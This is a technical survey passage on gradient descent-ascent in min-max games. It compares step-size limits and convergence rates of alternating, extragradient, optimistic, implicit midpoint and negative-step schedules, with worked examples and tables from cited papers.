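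Lee and colleagues also counted gradient computations in random quadratic games with 100 variables per player. With μ = 0.01 and both the largest curvature and the coupling's largest singular value equal to 1, simultaneous GDA needed about 104,000 computations, alternating GDA 568 and extragradient 309. With that singular value doubled, the counts were about 417,000, 777 and 348. The count for simultaneous GDA quadrupled, consistent with scaling as the square of the coupling number, while the other two rose by 37% and 13%.

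### Curvature for one player only

Small steps still converge when only the y-player has curvature, as in f = σxy − ½μy². No term damps x directly, but rotation keeps turning error in x into error in y, which the y-player's curvature then damps.

The determinant of the update matrix is 1 − ημ + η²σ². When μ is below 2σ the eigenvalues are a complex pair, so this determinant is their squared modulus, and simultaneous GDA converges exactly when

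η < μ/σ².

For σ = 1 and μ = 0.1, the step-size limit is 0.1, about half the limit when both players have curvature. Convergence at the best step size is about four times slower, taking about 1,840 steps for a tenfold reduction.

The same holds with more variables if the y-player has curvature in every direction and every change in x affects y's gradient through the coupling. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) applies this to adversarial networks, but warns that eigenvalues with large imaginary parts may still require intractably small learning rates. According to Guodong Zhang and colleagues, the local rates also hold if the smallest singular value of the coupling is comparable to L. Simultaneous GDA then takes order κ² steps and alternating GDA order κ, with κ now computed from the y-player's curvature alone.

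Wang and Chizat show that a curved term in just one variable of one player generically suffices. Every plane of rotation must contain some curved direction. If we add ½μx₁² to the payoff for the earlier matrix with 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it, both planes are damped, because x₁ moves in both. If the matrix is instead diagonal with entries 3 and 1, the singular values are the same, but x₂ and y₂ form their own plane without any curvature, so simultaneous GDA spirals outward there at every step size.

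When curvature is weak compared with rotation, the damping in each plane is the average curvature along the two players' directions in that plane. For the matrix with 2 on the diagonal, this average is μ/4 in both planes, and the plane with σ = 3 limits the step size to about μ/18. Wang and Chizat find that in a game with many variables, randomly oriented coupling and well-spread curvature, the speed of convergence depends on the average curvature rather than the smallest, provided the steps are small enough that overshoot is negligible. In a minimisation problem, by contrast, a single flat direction would stop convergence.

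### Noisy gradients and the choice of schedule

The guarantee weakens when the uncurved player's problem is not even convex. In a nonconvex-PŁ game, the x-player's cost can have any smooth shape, but the y-player's problem satisfies an inequality named after Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz:

½‖∇ᵧf(x, y)‖² ≥ μ(Φ(x) − f(x, y)), where Φ(x) is the maximum of f(x, y) over y.

The y-player's gradient can therefore be small only if its payoff is nearly the best available. The player may have many best replies, and its payoff need not be concave, but every local maximum of that payoff is also a global maximum. Finding a Nash equilibrium may be intractable, so the usual goal is a point where the gradient of Φ has norm at most ε.

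Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, asks how well GDA can do here if someone tunes its steps as well as possible. The gradients are noisy, with variance s². In round t, the y-player uses step ηₜ and the x-player a smaller step ηₜ/ρ, where the ratio ρ is fixed and the ηₜ are chosen in advance and never increase. Ha proves that for small ε the worst case takes at least on the order of

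κ²LΔ/ε² + κ⁴LΔs²/ε⁴

steps, where Δ bounds how far Φ starts above its lowest value. Earlier work had already shown that GDA can achieve this order. A modified rule called Smoothed-AGDA replaces κ² with κ and κ⁴ with κ², apart from logarithmic factors.

The proof gives a bad game for every step-size schedule. Suppose first that ρ is at least of order κ². If the step size is 8/L or more in at least about half the rounds, the bad game can be a multiple of xy − y². With x held fixed, each of these large steps at least triples the y-player's distance from its best reply, and a suitable starting point keeps the x-player away from its minimum during the large steps.

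If most of the steps are small enough to be stable, Ha uses a game with two separate parts. In one part, the x-player descends a long, gentle slope of constant steepness. Ha sets the slope's length according to S, the sum of the stable steps, so that the x-player is still on the slope when play ends. The squared gradient there is of order ρΔ/S (or LΔ, if that is smaller), so a schedule with small steps leaves a large error.

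In the other part, the error grows with S. Noise in a gradient displaces the y-player's variables, and while they readjust, the x-player follows a misleading gradient away from its minimum. This error takes an elapsed time of about κ/L to build up and about ρ/(Lκ) to decay, which is ρ/κ² times as long. Over T rounds, such errors contribute an average squared gradient of order κ⁴Ls²S/(ρT). The product of this and the corridor's ρΔ/S doesn't depend on S or ρ, so no choice of either can make both errors small.

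A ratio well below κ² fails for another reason. *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics* (2026) constructs a game in which the continuous-time motion follows a periodic orbit even though both players satisfy the PŁ inequality. Smaller steps don't restore convergence because the continuous-time motion they approximate is itself periodic. Ha adapts the idea so that, under GDA with exact gradients and any non-increasing step-size schedule, the size of the gradient of Φ always stays above a fixed positive value.

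Under these rules, the best ratio is of order κ², and a constant step is as good as any decreasing one, up to a constant factor. Without noise, that step is of order 1/L. With noise, it should be of order √(Δ/(LT))/s when that is smaller than 1/L, so a longer planned run then needs a smaller step from the start.

The bound doesn't cover step sizes that sometimes increase or turn negative, and such step sizes help in strongly convex-strongly concave games. Shugart and Altschuler pair up the rounds and pick a player at random for each pair. That player steps backward and then forward, while the other takes one forward step. The expected number of steps then grows like κ instead of κ², with no change to GDA except the schedule. Whether a similar schedule would beat Ha's bound in nonconvex-PŁ games is an open question.

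## How large a step can alternating and look-ahead rules take?

Simultaneous GDA has no stable step size in a purely bilinear game. Players can get one by updating in turn, or by correcting each gradient for the opponent's expected move. In a plane with singular value σ, the behavior of all these rules depends on the step size η only through the effective step a = ησ, so a rule that is stable for every a < c is stable in the whole game when η‖A‖ < c.

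If the update matrix is two by two, with trace T and determinant D, its eigenvalues solve λ² − Tλ + D = 0. Both have modulus below one exactly when D < 1 and |T| < 1 + D.

### Taking turns

With x and y measured from equilibrium, one round of alternating GDA gives

x′ = x − ay and y′ = y + ax′ = ax + (1 − a²)y.

The update matrix has determinant 1 and trace 2 − a². Its eigenvalues multiply to one, so they can't both lie inside the unit circle, and no value of a makes the last iterate converge from every starting point. When a is below 2, the eigenvalues are a complex pair of modulus one. When a is above 2, they are real and negative, and one of them has modulus above one. At a = 2.1, for example, they are about −1.88 and −0.53. The players then jump from one side of the equilibrium to the other, and their distance from it eventually grows by a factor of about 1.88 per step.

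A conserved quantity shows what the players do below the limit. From the two updates,

x′² − x² = −ay(x′ + x) and y′² − y² = ax′(y′ + y).

Adding these, the terms in x′y cancel, which leaves

x′² + y′² − ax′y′ = x² + y² − axy.

The players therefore stay on a level curve of x² + y² − axy. For a below 2, this curve is an ellipse around the equilibrium, with its long axis along x = y. At a = 0.1 the long axis is 5% longer than the short one, and at a = 1.9 it is more than six times as long. With a = 1, players who start at (1, 0) visit (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1) and (0, −1) before returning to (1, 0). The average of these six points is the equilibrium. Above a = 2, the level curve is a hyperbola, whose branches extend to infinity.

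Each half of the round also preserves area, because it shifts one coordinate by a multiple of the other. Bailey and colleagues combine this with the fact that the orbit is bounded to show that the players repeatedly return arbitrarily close to their starting point. Preserving area alone would not be enough, because at a = 2.1 a round still preserves area but stretches a patch of starting points in one direction and squeezes it in another.

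The players may use different step sizes. In the whole game, with u = x − x∗ and v = y − y∗, the conserved quantity is then

‖u‖²/η₁ + ‖v‖²/η₂ − u·Av,

and the orbit stays bounded if √(η₁η₂)‖A‖ < 2. When ‖A‖ = 1, the x-player can safely use a step size of 10 if the y-player uses 0.1. The same substitution of √(η₁η₂) for η works for the other rules below, since dividing x by √η₁ and y by √η₂ gives both players the same effective step.

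The inequality has to be strict. Bailey (2021), in *O(1/T) Time-Average Convergence in a Generalization of Multiagent Zero-Sum Games*, gives an example at exactly a = 2. In the game xy with η = 2, players who start at (0, −2) move to (4, 6), (−8, −10), (12, 14) and so on. These points lie on a pair of parallel lines instead of an ellipse, and the players alternate between the lines, moving further out at each step. Their time averages don't converge either, but alternate between values near 2 and −2.

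This limit applies to the unconstrained game. For players who choose probabilities, *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) analyzes steps of at most 1/(2‖A‖), a quarter of that limit.

### Regret stays bounded even when play diverges

Bailey and colleagues proved that a player who uses alternating GDA has an average regret of order 1/T at any fixed step size, whatever the opponent does. The proof is short. Count each of the opponent's strategies twice, as alternating play requires, and replace each gradient Ayₜ + b with (xₜ − xₜ₊₁)/η. The x-player's total regret against a fixed strategy x, measured just after its own move in round T + 1, then telescopes to

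(‖x₀ − x‖² − ‖x_{T+1} − x‖²)/η.

This is at most ‖x₀ − x‖²/η, a constant. The bound decreases as η grows, so it doesn't show when a step is too long.

This is consistent with the example at a = 2, where the averages failed to converge. The argument that low regret gives good averages relies on the players' received payoffs cancelling when we add their regrets. In alternating play they don't cancel completely, because each player measures its regret after its own moves, and a term f(x₀, y₀) − f(x_{T+1}, y_{T+1}) remains. This term is bounded if the players stay on an ellipse, but above a = 2 it grows exponentially and the regret bound no longer controls the averages.

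Bailey therefore proves convergence of the averages without using regret. The proof uses the earlier identity

Aȳ + b = −(x_T − x₀)/(ηT),

which failed to help simultaneous players. Here the numerator stays bounded when η‖A‖ < 2, so the average's residual falls like 1/T. The constant depends on how long the ellipse is. If the players start at (1, 0), their distance from equilibrium can reach 1/√(1 − a/2), which is 1.15 at a = 0.5 but 4.5 at a = 1.9, so a step just inside the limit is rarely the best choice.

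### Extragradient

In one plane, extragradient's look-ahead point is

x̃ = x − ay and ỹ = y + ax.

The gradients at that point give the actual move:

x′ = x − aỹ = (1 − a²)x − ay

y′ = y + ax̃ = (1 − a²)y + ax.

Squaring and adding, the squared distance changes by a factor of

(1 − a²)² + a² = 1 − a² + a⁴

at every step, in every direction. This is below one exactly when a < 1. It is smallest at a² = ½, where the factor is ¾ and the distance itself falls by about 13% per step. At a = 1 each round turns the players by a right angle and leaves their distance unchanged.

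Simultaneous GDA ends each small step outside the circle because it omits a correction of about −½a²x. Extragradient adds −a²x, which is twice the correction needed, so it ends inside the circle.

### Optimistic GDA

Extragradient requires two gradients per player in each round. Optimistic GDA gets a similar effect from one by reusing the previous gradient:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 2ayₜ + ayₜ₋₁

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + 2axₜ − axₜ₋₁.

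Each player takes the current gradient and adds its change since the last round, a guess that the gradient will keep changing in the same way. Because the rule involves two past rounds, its update matrix is four by four. Combining the strategies into one complex number, z = x + iy, makes the algebra easier. The two updates become

zₜ₊₁ = (1 + 2ia)zₜ − iazₜ₋₁,

and a solution of the form λᵗ must satisfy

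λ² − (1 + 2ia)λ + ia = 0, so λ = ½(1 + 2ia ± √(1 − 4a²)).

(The other two eigenvalues of the real matrix are the complex conjugates of these.) The larger root has squared modulus

½(1 + √(1 − 4a²)) for a ≤ ½,

2a² + a√(4a² − 1) for a ≥ ½.

Setting the second expression equal to one gives 3a² = 1, so optimistic GDA converges for a < 1/√3, about 0.577. Convergence gets faster as a increases to ½, where the modulus is 0.707. The modulus then rises back to one over the narrow range from a = ½ to a = 1/√3.

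de Montbrun and Renault (2022), in *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games*, prove these formulas for every nonzero payoff matrix, including rectangular and singular ones. If η is below 1/(2‖A‖), the distance shrinks in the long run by a factor of

√(½(1 + √(1 − 4η²σₘᵢₙ²)))

per step, where σₘᵢₙ is the smallest nonzero singular value. For longer steps, the factor is the larger of the two moduli at σₘᵢₙ and ‖A‖. No better factor holds for all starting points. If η equals 1/(2σᵢ) for some singular value, two eigenvalues coincide, and the proof guarantees only factors slightly larger than the formula's. When the game has many equilibria, the players converge to the one nearest their starting pair, whatever the step size.

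### Three published limits for the same rule

Papers often give 1/(2‖A‖) as the largest step for optimistic GDA, but the rule becomes unstable only at a larger step. Bailey takes the figure from Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), *Convergence Rate of O(1/k) for Optimistic Gradient and Extra-gradient Methods*. Their theorem shows that in smooth convex-concave games, the payoff gap of the averaged strategies falls like one over the number of rounds. Bilinear games are a special case, so they may allow a larger step than the whole class does.

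In the bilinear case, the formula for the modulus also changes at ½. According to de Montbrun and Renault, no earlier analysis had considered a step longer than 1/(2‖A‖), and some used much shorter ones, such as 0.35/‖A‖ or 0.16/‖A‖. When the singular values are very unequal, the shrinkage per step is nearly proportional to η², and the best step is close to 1/(√3‖A‖). Players who stay at 1/(2‖A‖) then need only about a third more steps. When all the nonzero singular values are equal, 1/(2‖A‖) is the best step.

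Kim and Bailey give a different limit, stating that the averages of optimistic gradient descent converge if and only if √(η₁η₂) ≤ 1/‖A‖. But at a = 1 the formula above gives a squared modulus of 2 + √3, so the distance from equilibrium grows 1.93-fold per step and the average diverges too. They may have used a different convention. If their η is the whole multiplier on the current gradient, which is 2η here, the safe step becomes 1/‖A‖ and the exact limit about 1.155/‖A‖, so "only if" would still be wrong. The error doesn't affect their method for computing an equilibrium, which uses alternating GDA, and their limit for that rule, 2/‖A‖, is correct.

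### The rules side by side

| Rule | Limit on η‖A‖ | Last iterate below the limit | Time average below the limit | New gradients per player per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous GDA | None is stable | Spirals outward | Diverges | 1 |
| Alternating GDA | 2 | Cycles within bounds | Converges like 1/T | 1 |
| Extragradient | 1 | Converges exponentially | Converges like 1/T | 2 |
| Optimistic GDA | 1/√3 ≈ 0.577 | Converges exponentially | Converges like 1/T | 1 |

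The earlier matrix, with 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it, shows how sharp these limits are. Its singular values are 3 and 1, so each limit on η is a third of the figure above. Suppose the x-player starts one unit from equilibrium in its first entry and the y-player starts at equilibrium. Optimistic players also need a previous pair of strategies, which we set equal to the first. The distances from equilibrium after 100 steps are as follows.

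| Rule | Limit on η | Just inside | Distance | Just outside | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating GDA | 0.667 | 0.63 | 1.7 | 0.70 | 3.1 × 10²⁷ |
| Extragradient | 0.333 | 0.32 | 0.018 | 0.35 | 149 |
| Optimistic GDA | 0.192 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 169 |

The 1.7 in the first row is the players' distance after 100 steps. This distance varies as they orbit but never exceeds 3.14. In all three unstable runs, the divergence comes from the plane with σ = 3. In the other plane, alternating players keep cycling, while extragradient and optimistic players converge.

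Alternating GDA fails much more abruptly than extragradient or optimistic GDA. Its eigenvalues meet at −1 when a = 2 and then separate along the real line, so just past the limit, the growth per step rises roughly in proportion to the square root of a − 2. Even at a = 2.001, the players' distance from equilibrium eventually grows by 6.5% per step. With extragradient and optimistic GDA, the growth rate changes smoothly as the step size passes the limit, and in the runs above the distance grows by less than 6% per step. Someone who raises the step size until training looks unstable would therefore have little warning with alternating GDA. Implicit rules, such as the midpoint method of Xue and Bailey, have no step-size limit.

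### Longer steps and faster convergence

A rule can allow large steps and still be slow. In the same game, the best step for extragradient is 0.316, which cuts the distance to equilibrium tenfold in about 49 steps, or 98 gradients per player. The best step for optimistic GDA is 0.190, about 1% below its limit, and the same reduction takes about 120 steps and 120 gradients per player. Alternating players get no closer to equilibrium in the long run, and cutting the error of their average tenfold takes about ten times as many rounds in total.

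Longer steps do help time averages, though. The residual of optimistic GDA's average is also of order 1/(ηT), so a rule that permits a larger η has an advantage. Bailey tested this on 270 random zero-sum games with 5, 10 or 20 players and 5, 10 or 20 strategies per player, using an extension of alternating GDA to many players. Each method ran for 30 seconds on each game. Alternating GDA, with a step four times as long, did better in every game, and its averages were about 2.6 times closer to equilibrium than those of optimistic GDA. Implementing optimistic GDA more efficiently, by storing the previous gradient, reduced this factor to about 1.8.

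Alternating GDA's advantage comes from its longer step. In Bailey's games with ten players and ten strategies, its averages were about 1.3 times closer to equilibrium than those of optimistic GDA when its step was twice as large, but about one and a half times as far away when the step sizes were equal.

The experiment compares only averages, which leaves out the exponential convergence of optimistic GDA's last iterate, so it doesn't show that alternating GDA is the better way to find an equilibrium. Bailey also set both step sizes from a worst-case bound on ‖A‖. ‖A‖ tends to rise with the number of strategies, but in random games it stays far below that bound, so neither method was running close to its step-size limit.

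### Exact conditions when the look-ahead has its own size

Ordinary extragradient and optimistic GDA each fix the strength of the look-ahead. Zhang and Yu let it vary and give exact conditions for convergence in both simultaneous and alternating play. They call these Jacobi and Gauss–Seidel updates, after two classical ways of solving linear equations. When both players use the same multipliers, the conditions simplify to those in the table. For extragradient, γ is the step used to look ahead and α is the step used to move. For optimistic GDA, α multiplies the current gradient and β multiplies the previous one, which enters with the opposite sign. With momentum, each player also adds β times its last move. All the step multipliers are positive.

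| Rule | Simultaneous play converges if | Alternating play converges if |
|---|---|---|
| GDA | Never | Never, but stays bounded if α‖A‖ < 2 |
| Extragradient | α < 2γ/(1 + γ²‖A‖²) | α‖A‖(1 + γ‖A‖) < 2 |
| Optimistic GDA | β < α < 3β and β²‖A‖² < (3β − α)/(α + β) | β < α and (α + β)‖A‖ < 2 |
| Momentum | Never | −1 < β < 0 and α‖A‖ < 2(1 + β) |

Setting γ = α, or α = 2β, recovers the limits for simultaneous play derived above. For optimistic GDA, the alternating condition comes from the equation

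λ(λ − 1)² + σ²(αλ − β)² = 0.

With a small step and a suitable β, all the roots λ lie inside the unit circle. As the step grows, a root can reach the circle only at λ = −1, which happens when (α + β)σ = 2.

To converge, simultaneous optimistic players must give the previous gradient more than a third of the weight of the current one, because the look-ahead has to more than cancel the outward drift of simultaneous GDA. Alternating GDA has no such drift, so alternating optimistic players converge with any positive weight below that of the current gradient if the step is small enough. With the usual weights, alternating raises the limit on η from 0.577/‖A‖ to 0.667/‖A‖. In the numerical game with η = 0.20, simultaneous optimistic players diverge, but alternating ones converge by about 4% per step in the slower plane.

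For ordinary extragradient, the step-size limit stays at 1/‖A‖, but alternating play converges faster. For small a, simultaneous extragradient shrinks the distance to equilibrium by a fraction of about a²/2 per step, while alternating extragradient shrinks it by about a². The simultaneous rate is lower because half of the look-ahead's effect goes into cancelling the players' drift away from equilibrium. Alternating doesn't always widen the range of stable steps, since simultaneous players can use a larger α when the look-ahead γ is longer than 1/‖A‖.

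Momentum converges only if the players alternate and β is negative, which means each player partly undoes its last move. The usual positive momentum, which speeds up a single learner on a bowl-shaped loss, makes alternating players spiral outward. Negative momentum also lowers the step limit. With β = −½, α must be below 1/‖A‖, which is half the limit for alternating GDA.

Zhang and Yu also looked for the multipliers that converge fastest. For extragradient the answer is extreme: an ever longer look-ahead and an ever shorter move, with the product αγ fixed at 2/(σₘₐₓ² + σₘᵢₙ²), where σₘₐₓ = ‖A‖. In this limit the sideways motion disappears, and a step multiplies the distance in each plane by |1 − αγσ²|. The slowest factor is

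(κ² − 1)/(κ² + 1),

where κ is here the payoff condition number. In the numerical game κ is 3 and the factor is 0.8, so a tenfold reduction takes 11 steps instead of 49. This relies on the payoff being exactly bilinear, because the players compute gradients at points very far from where they are. If the payoff is even slightly curved, those gradients may reveal little about the game near the equilibrium.

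## Can a rule be stable at every step size?

All the rules considered so far are explicit, meaning each player can calculate its next strategy directly from gradients at points it already knows. No explicit rule with fixed coefficients can converge at every step size. In a plane with effective step a = ησ, the coefficients that determine the eigenvalues of the update matrix are polynomials in a. If the eigenvalues stayed inside the unit circle for every a, these polynomials would be bounded and therefore constant. The eigenvalues would then be the same as at a = 0, where neither player moves and at least one eigenvalue equals one.

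Implicit rules escape this argument by using the gradient at the point the players are about to reach:

x′ = x − ay′ and y′ = y + ax′.

The new strategies appear on both sides, so the players have to solve for them. The solution is

x′ = (x − ay)/(1 + a²) and y′ = (y + ax)/(1 + a²),

which is a step of simultaneous GDA with both coordinates then divided by 1 + a². Simultaneous GDA multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + a², so the implicit step divides it by 1 + a². It converges for every positive step size, and longer steps converge faster.

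This is the proximal-point method. *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods* (Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2019) traces it to Bernard Martinet in 1970 and R. Tyrrell Rockafellar in 1976. When A is invertible, the squared distance shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + η²σₘᵢₙ² per step. In the earlier game with singular values 3 and 1, reducing the distance tenfold takes seven steps at η = 1 and one step at η = 10, while extragradient needed about 49 steps at its best step size. Numerical analysts use implicit methods for a similar reason on stiff equations, where a fast component would force an explicit method to take tiny steps.

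The method also explains where the look-ahead rules get their limits. If z = x + iy, the implicit step is z′ = z/(1 − ia), and

1/(1 − ia) = 1 + ia + (ia)² + (ia)³ + …

Keeping two terms of the series gives simultaneous GDA, and keeping three gives extragradient. In *Competitive Gradient Descent*, Schäfer and Anandkumar (2019) interpret this kind of series as levels of anticipation. At the lowest level, a player assumes that its opponent will stay still. At the next, it assumes that its opponent is making that same assumption, and so on. But the series converges only for a < 1. When a > 1, its terms grow, so adding levels makes the prediction worse, and the players have to solve the equations instead.

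Stability at every step size also depends on the shape of the payoff. Essid, Tabak and Trigila (2019), in *An implicit gradient-descent procedure for minimax problems*, give the example f = ½(x² + y²), which has no equilibrium because the y-player can always gain by making y larger. The implicit rule gives y′ = y/(1 − η), so for η > 2 the players converge to (0, 0), where y is at its worst possible value. Essid and colleagues guard against this by rejecting any step unless

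f(x′, y) ≤ f(x′, y′) ≤ f(x, y′).

A step passes the test if each player does at least as well against the opponent's new strategy by moving as by staying put. The test never rejects a step in the game xy, but here it rejects every step size η above 2.

### The implicit midpoint rule

In July 2026, Xue and Bailey proposed implicit midpoint gradient descent, which uses the average of the old and new gradients:

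x′ = x − a(y + y′)/2 and y′ = y + a(x + x′)/2.

Multiplying the first equation's change by x′ + x and the second's by y′ + y gives

x′² − x² = −a(x + x′)(y + y′)/2 and y′² − y² = a(x + x′)(y + y′)/2.

The two changes cancel, so the distance from equilibrium stays exactly the same whatever the step size. Simultaneous GDA leaves the circle along a tangent, whereas the midpoint rule moves along a chord from one point of the circle to another. In complex form,

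z′ = z(1 + ia/2)/(1 − ia/2),

which is a rotation by 2·arctan(a/2). For a = 1, players at (1, 0) move to (0.6, 0.8), a turn of 53°, where the continuous motion would turn them by 57°. For a = 2 they turn by exactly 90°, and as a grows the angle approaches 180°.

For the whole game, stack the two players' strategies in one vector w and let G be the matrix with blocks 0 and −A in its first row and Aᵀ and 0 in its second. The update matrix is

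M = (I − ½ηG)⁻¹(I + ½ηG).

Because Gᵀ = −G, transposing M swaps the signs in its two factors. The factors commute, so MᵀM = I. M is therefore orthogonal and preserves the length of every vector.

Here stability means only that the players stay within bounds. They never get closer to the equilibrium, so anyone who wants to find it has to average. Let d be the starting distance from equilibrium. Xue and Bailey prove that after T rounds the residual of the average, for both players together, is at most

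(d/T)(2/η + ‖A‖).

A longer step reduces the first term but not the second, so the bound levels off at d‖A‖/T. The second term arises because the average counts the first strategy in full and leaves out the last. If each gets half weight instead, adding up the updates gives a residual of exactly ‖w_T − w₀‖/(ηT), which is at most 2d/(ηT).

Setting T = 1 in this bound gives Xue and Bailey's result that the average of the first two strategies has a residual of at most 2d/η. A large enough step therefore brings the average arbitrarily close to equilibrium. With such a step, the players jump almost to the opposite side of the circle, so the midpoint of the jump is near the centre. In one plane, the average's distance from equilibrium is 1/√(1 + a²/4) times the starting distance, or about 2% of it for a = 100.

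The proximal-point method also achieves this in a single iteration, without averaging, although Xue and Bailey call theirs the only known method that does. In their method, the average of the first two strategies is z/(1 − ia/2), which is where a proximal-point step of half the size lands. Essid and colleagues had already noted in 2019 that the implicit rule solves the game xy in one step as η goes to infinity.

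### The experiment and its step sizes

Xue and Bailey compared their rule with alternating and optimistic GDA on random games with 20 strategies per player. They drew the entries of A uniformly between −1 and 1 and the linear terms from a standard normal distribution. The table gives the residual of the time average, as a mean over 30 runs.

| Rule | Step size η | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps | 3,000 steps |
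|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit midpoint | 0.5 | 0.0198 | 0.0092 | 0.0050 |
| Alternating GDA | 0.1 | 0.0651 | 0.0394 | 0.0236 |
| Optimistic GDA | 0.025 | 0.2391 | 0.0864 | 0.0745 |

The ranking was the same when each rule had half a second of computing time, including the time the midpoint rule needed to prepare its matrices. The residuals were then 0.00008, 0.00038 and 0.0021.

Much of the gap comes from the step sizes. After 3,000 steps, alternating GDA's residual was 4.7 times that of the midpoint rule, which used a step five times as long. Optimistic GDA's residual was about 15 times the midpoint rule's, with a step one-twentieth as long. These residuals fall roughly like 1/(ηT), so we would expect gaps of about this size from the difference in step sizes alone.

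Xue and Bailey could have used larger steps for the two explicit rules. They set the steps from the worst-case bound ‖A‖ ≤ 20, but the largest singular value of such a random matrix is typically about 5. At that value, alternating GDA would stay bounded up to a step of about 0.4, and optimistic GDA would converge up to about 0.11. They also tried smaller steps but no larger ones, and the largest step they tried did best for both rules. So the experiment doesn't show how the rules compare when each is well tuned, but it does illustrate a practical advantage of the midpoint rule, which is safe to run without an estimate of ‖A‖.

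### What the inverse costs

The midpoint rule is stable, but it requires a matrix inverse. For a dense game, computing the inverse takes on the order of k³ operations, after which each step takes on the order of k², like a step of GDA. Xue and Bailey argue that the initial computation becomes negligible over a long run. But solving the equilibrium equations directly also takes on the order of k³ operations.

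With very long steps, the rule practically solves those equations itself. As η goes to infinity in a game with an invertible A, M approaches −I and the update approaches

w′ = 2w∗ − w,

where w∗ is the equilibrium. This reflects the players through the equilibrium, and anyone who can compute the reflection can compute w∗.

Xue and Bailey do not argue that their rule is better than direct linear algebra for solving a single unconstrained game. In games where players choose probabilities, the inverse covers only the strategies in use and has to be recomputed whenever that set changes. They suggest using another rule to identify the set before switching to theirs. But once the set is known, the equilibrium can usually be found by solving a linear system, as in the unconstrained case.

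The payoff condition number also affects the inverse. The x-player's part of the update involves inverting I + ¼η²AAᵀ, whose condition number is

(1 + ¼η²σₘₐₓ²)/(1 + ¼η²σₘᵢₙ²).

This is close to one for very short steps and approaches the square of the payoff condition number for very long ones. The table shows the trade-off for Moler's two-by-two matrix, which has a payoff condition number of about 1,623. The last column gives the distance of the two-step average from equilibrium in the plane with the smaller singular value, as a fraction of the starting distance.

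| Step size η | Condition number of the matrix to invert | Distance remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 350,000 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 million | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 2.6 million | 0.025 |

The identity matrix keeps I + ¼η²AAᵀ well conditioned only when the step is too short to make much progress in the slow plane. With a condition number of 2.6 million, double-precision arithmetic can lose about six of its roughly 16 digits. Inverting I − ½ηG directly is safer, because its condition number is the square root of the one in the table. At η = 10,000 its condition number is about 1,620, almost the same as for solving the equilibrium equations.

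One can also avoid computing the full inverse. In Schäfer and Anandkumar's competitive gradient descent, each player moves to the equilibrium of a local bilinear approximation of the game, with a penalty on long moves. On a bilinear game this is the proximal-point method. They solve the linear system with Krylov methods, which build up an approximate solution from repeated matrix–vector products. For the best-known of these, the conjugate gradient method, the number of products grows at most like the square root of the system's condition number. This bound is roughly proportional to η‖A‖ until it levels off at the payoff condition number. Doubling the step size can therefore double the computation per step, which partly restores the old limit on the step size.

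Larger steps can still speed up learning. On a nonconvex matrix-estimation problem, Schäfer and Anandkumar found that their method roughly matched optimistic GDA at the same step size. Their method also remained stable at larger steps where the other methods diverged, and without noise, it was then more than twice as fast as the others, measured in gradient computations.

### Do the players need only local information?

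Xue and Bailey also write their update as a sequence of separate calculations for each player, and say that the players do not have to share information. With the signs used here, the players first compute

x̂ = x − ½ηAy − ηb and ŷ = y + ½ηAᵀx + ηc.

The x-player then subtracts ½ηAŷ from x̂ and multiplies the result by (I + ¼η²AAᵀ)⁻¹. The y-player does the same with the roles reversed.

Each player inverts its own k by k matrix separately, but to do the calculations it needs more than its own gradient, which is all GDA requires. The x-player, whose gradient is Ay + b, must also know AAᵀ, which depends on the whole payoff matrix. It needs Aŷ too, so the opponent must either play the intermediate strategy ŷ or reveal it. And since x̂ gives b twice the weight of Ay, the x-player must know these two parts of its gradient separately.

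### Converging with negative steps

Shugart and Altschuler make GDA converge on bilinear games by changing only its step sizes. In the game xy, let α be the x-player's step in a given round and β the y-player's. The update matrix then has determinant 1 + αβ. By the earlier area argument, a schedule without negative steps can't converge from every starting point. Neither can a schedule in which both players always use the same step, positive or negative, because the determinant is then 1 + α².

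Constant steps fail even when the two players' steps have opposite signs. For α = h and β = −h, the determinant is 1 − h², but the eigenvalues are 1 + h and 1 − h, so the players move away from equilibrium in one direction while approaching it in another. A schedule that works must therefore vary over time, treat the players differently and include negative steps.

The simplest such schedule alternates between two kinds of round. In one, α = h and β = −h, so both players lower the payoff. In the next, α = −h and β = h, so both raise it. After the pair of rounds,

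x″ = (1 − h²)x and y″ = (1 − h²)y.

With h = ½, players at (1, 0) move to (1, −½) and then to (¾, 0). The next two rounds take them to (¾, −⅜) and (9/16, 0). Their distance from the equilibrium rises in the first round of each pair but falls by a quarter over the pair. With h = 1, they reach the equilibrium after two rounds.

The players undo their sideways moves, but not completely, because the gradient has changed in the meantime. The two rounds together amount to a step of ordinary gradient descent, with step size h², on half the squared length of the game's gradient. Over those rounds, the players are in effect jointly minimising this function, which is bowl-shaped and has its minimum at the equilibrium.

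In a larger game, each pair of rounds multiplies the distance in each plane by |1 − h²σ²|. If every singular value is positive, the method therefore converges for any fixed h with h‖A‖ < √2. For singular values 3 and 1, the best fixed h is about 0.447. Each pair of rounds then cuts the distance by 20%, so a tenfold reduction takes 11 pairs.

Changing h between pairs is faster. For a run of T pairs, Shugart and Altschuler set hₜ = 1/√rₜ, where

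rₜ = ½(σₘₐₓ² + σₘᵢₙ²) + ½(σₘₐₓ² − σₘᵢₙ²)·cos((2t + 1)π/(2T)), for t = 0, …, T − 1.

The rₜ are the roots of a Chebyshev polynomial, which stays as small as possible between σₘᵢₙ² and σₘₐₓ² relative to its value at zero. If κ is the payoff condition number, the distance after T pairs is at most about

2((κ − 1)/(κ + 1))ᵀ

times the starting distance. The number of rounds then grows like κ, whereas it grows like κ² with a fixed h. Shugart and Altschuler prove that no method that builds its moves from past gradients has a better guarantee over all bilinear games with the same bounds on their singular values. In the example, a tenfold reduction takes five pairs, or ten gradients per player.

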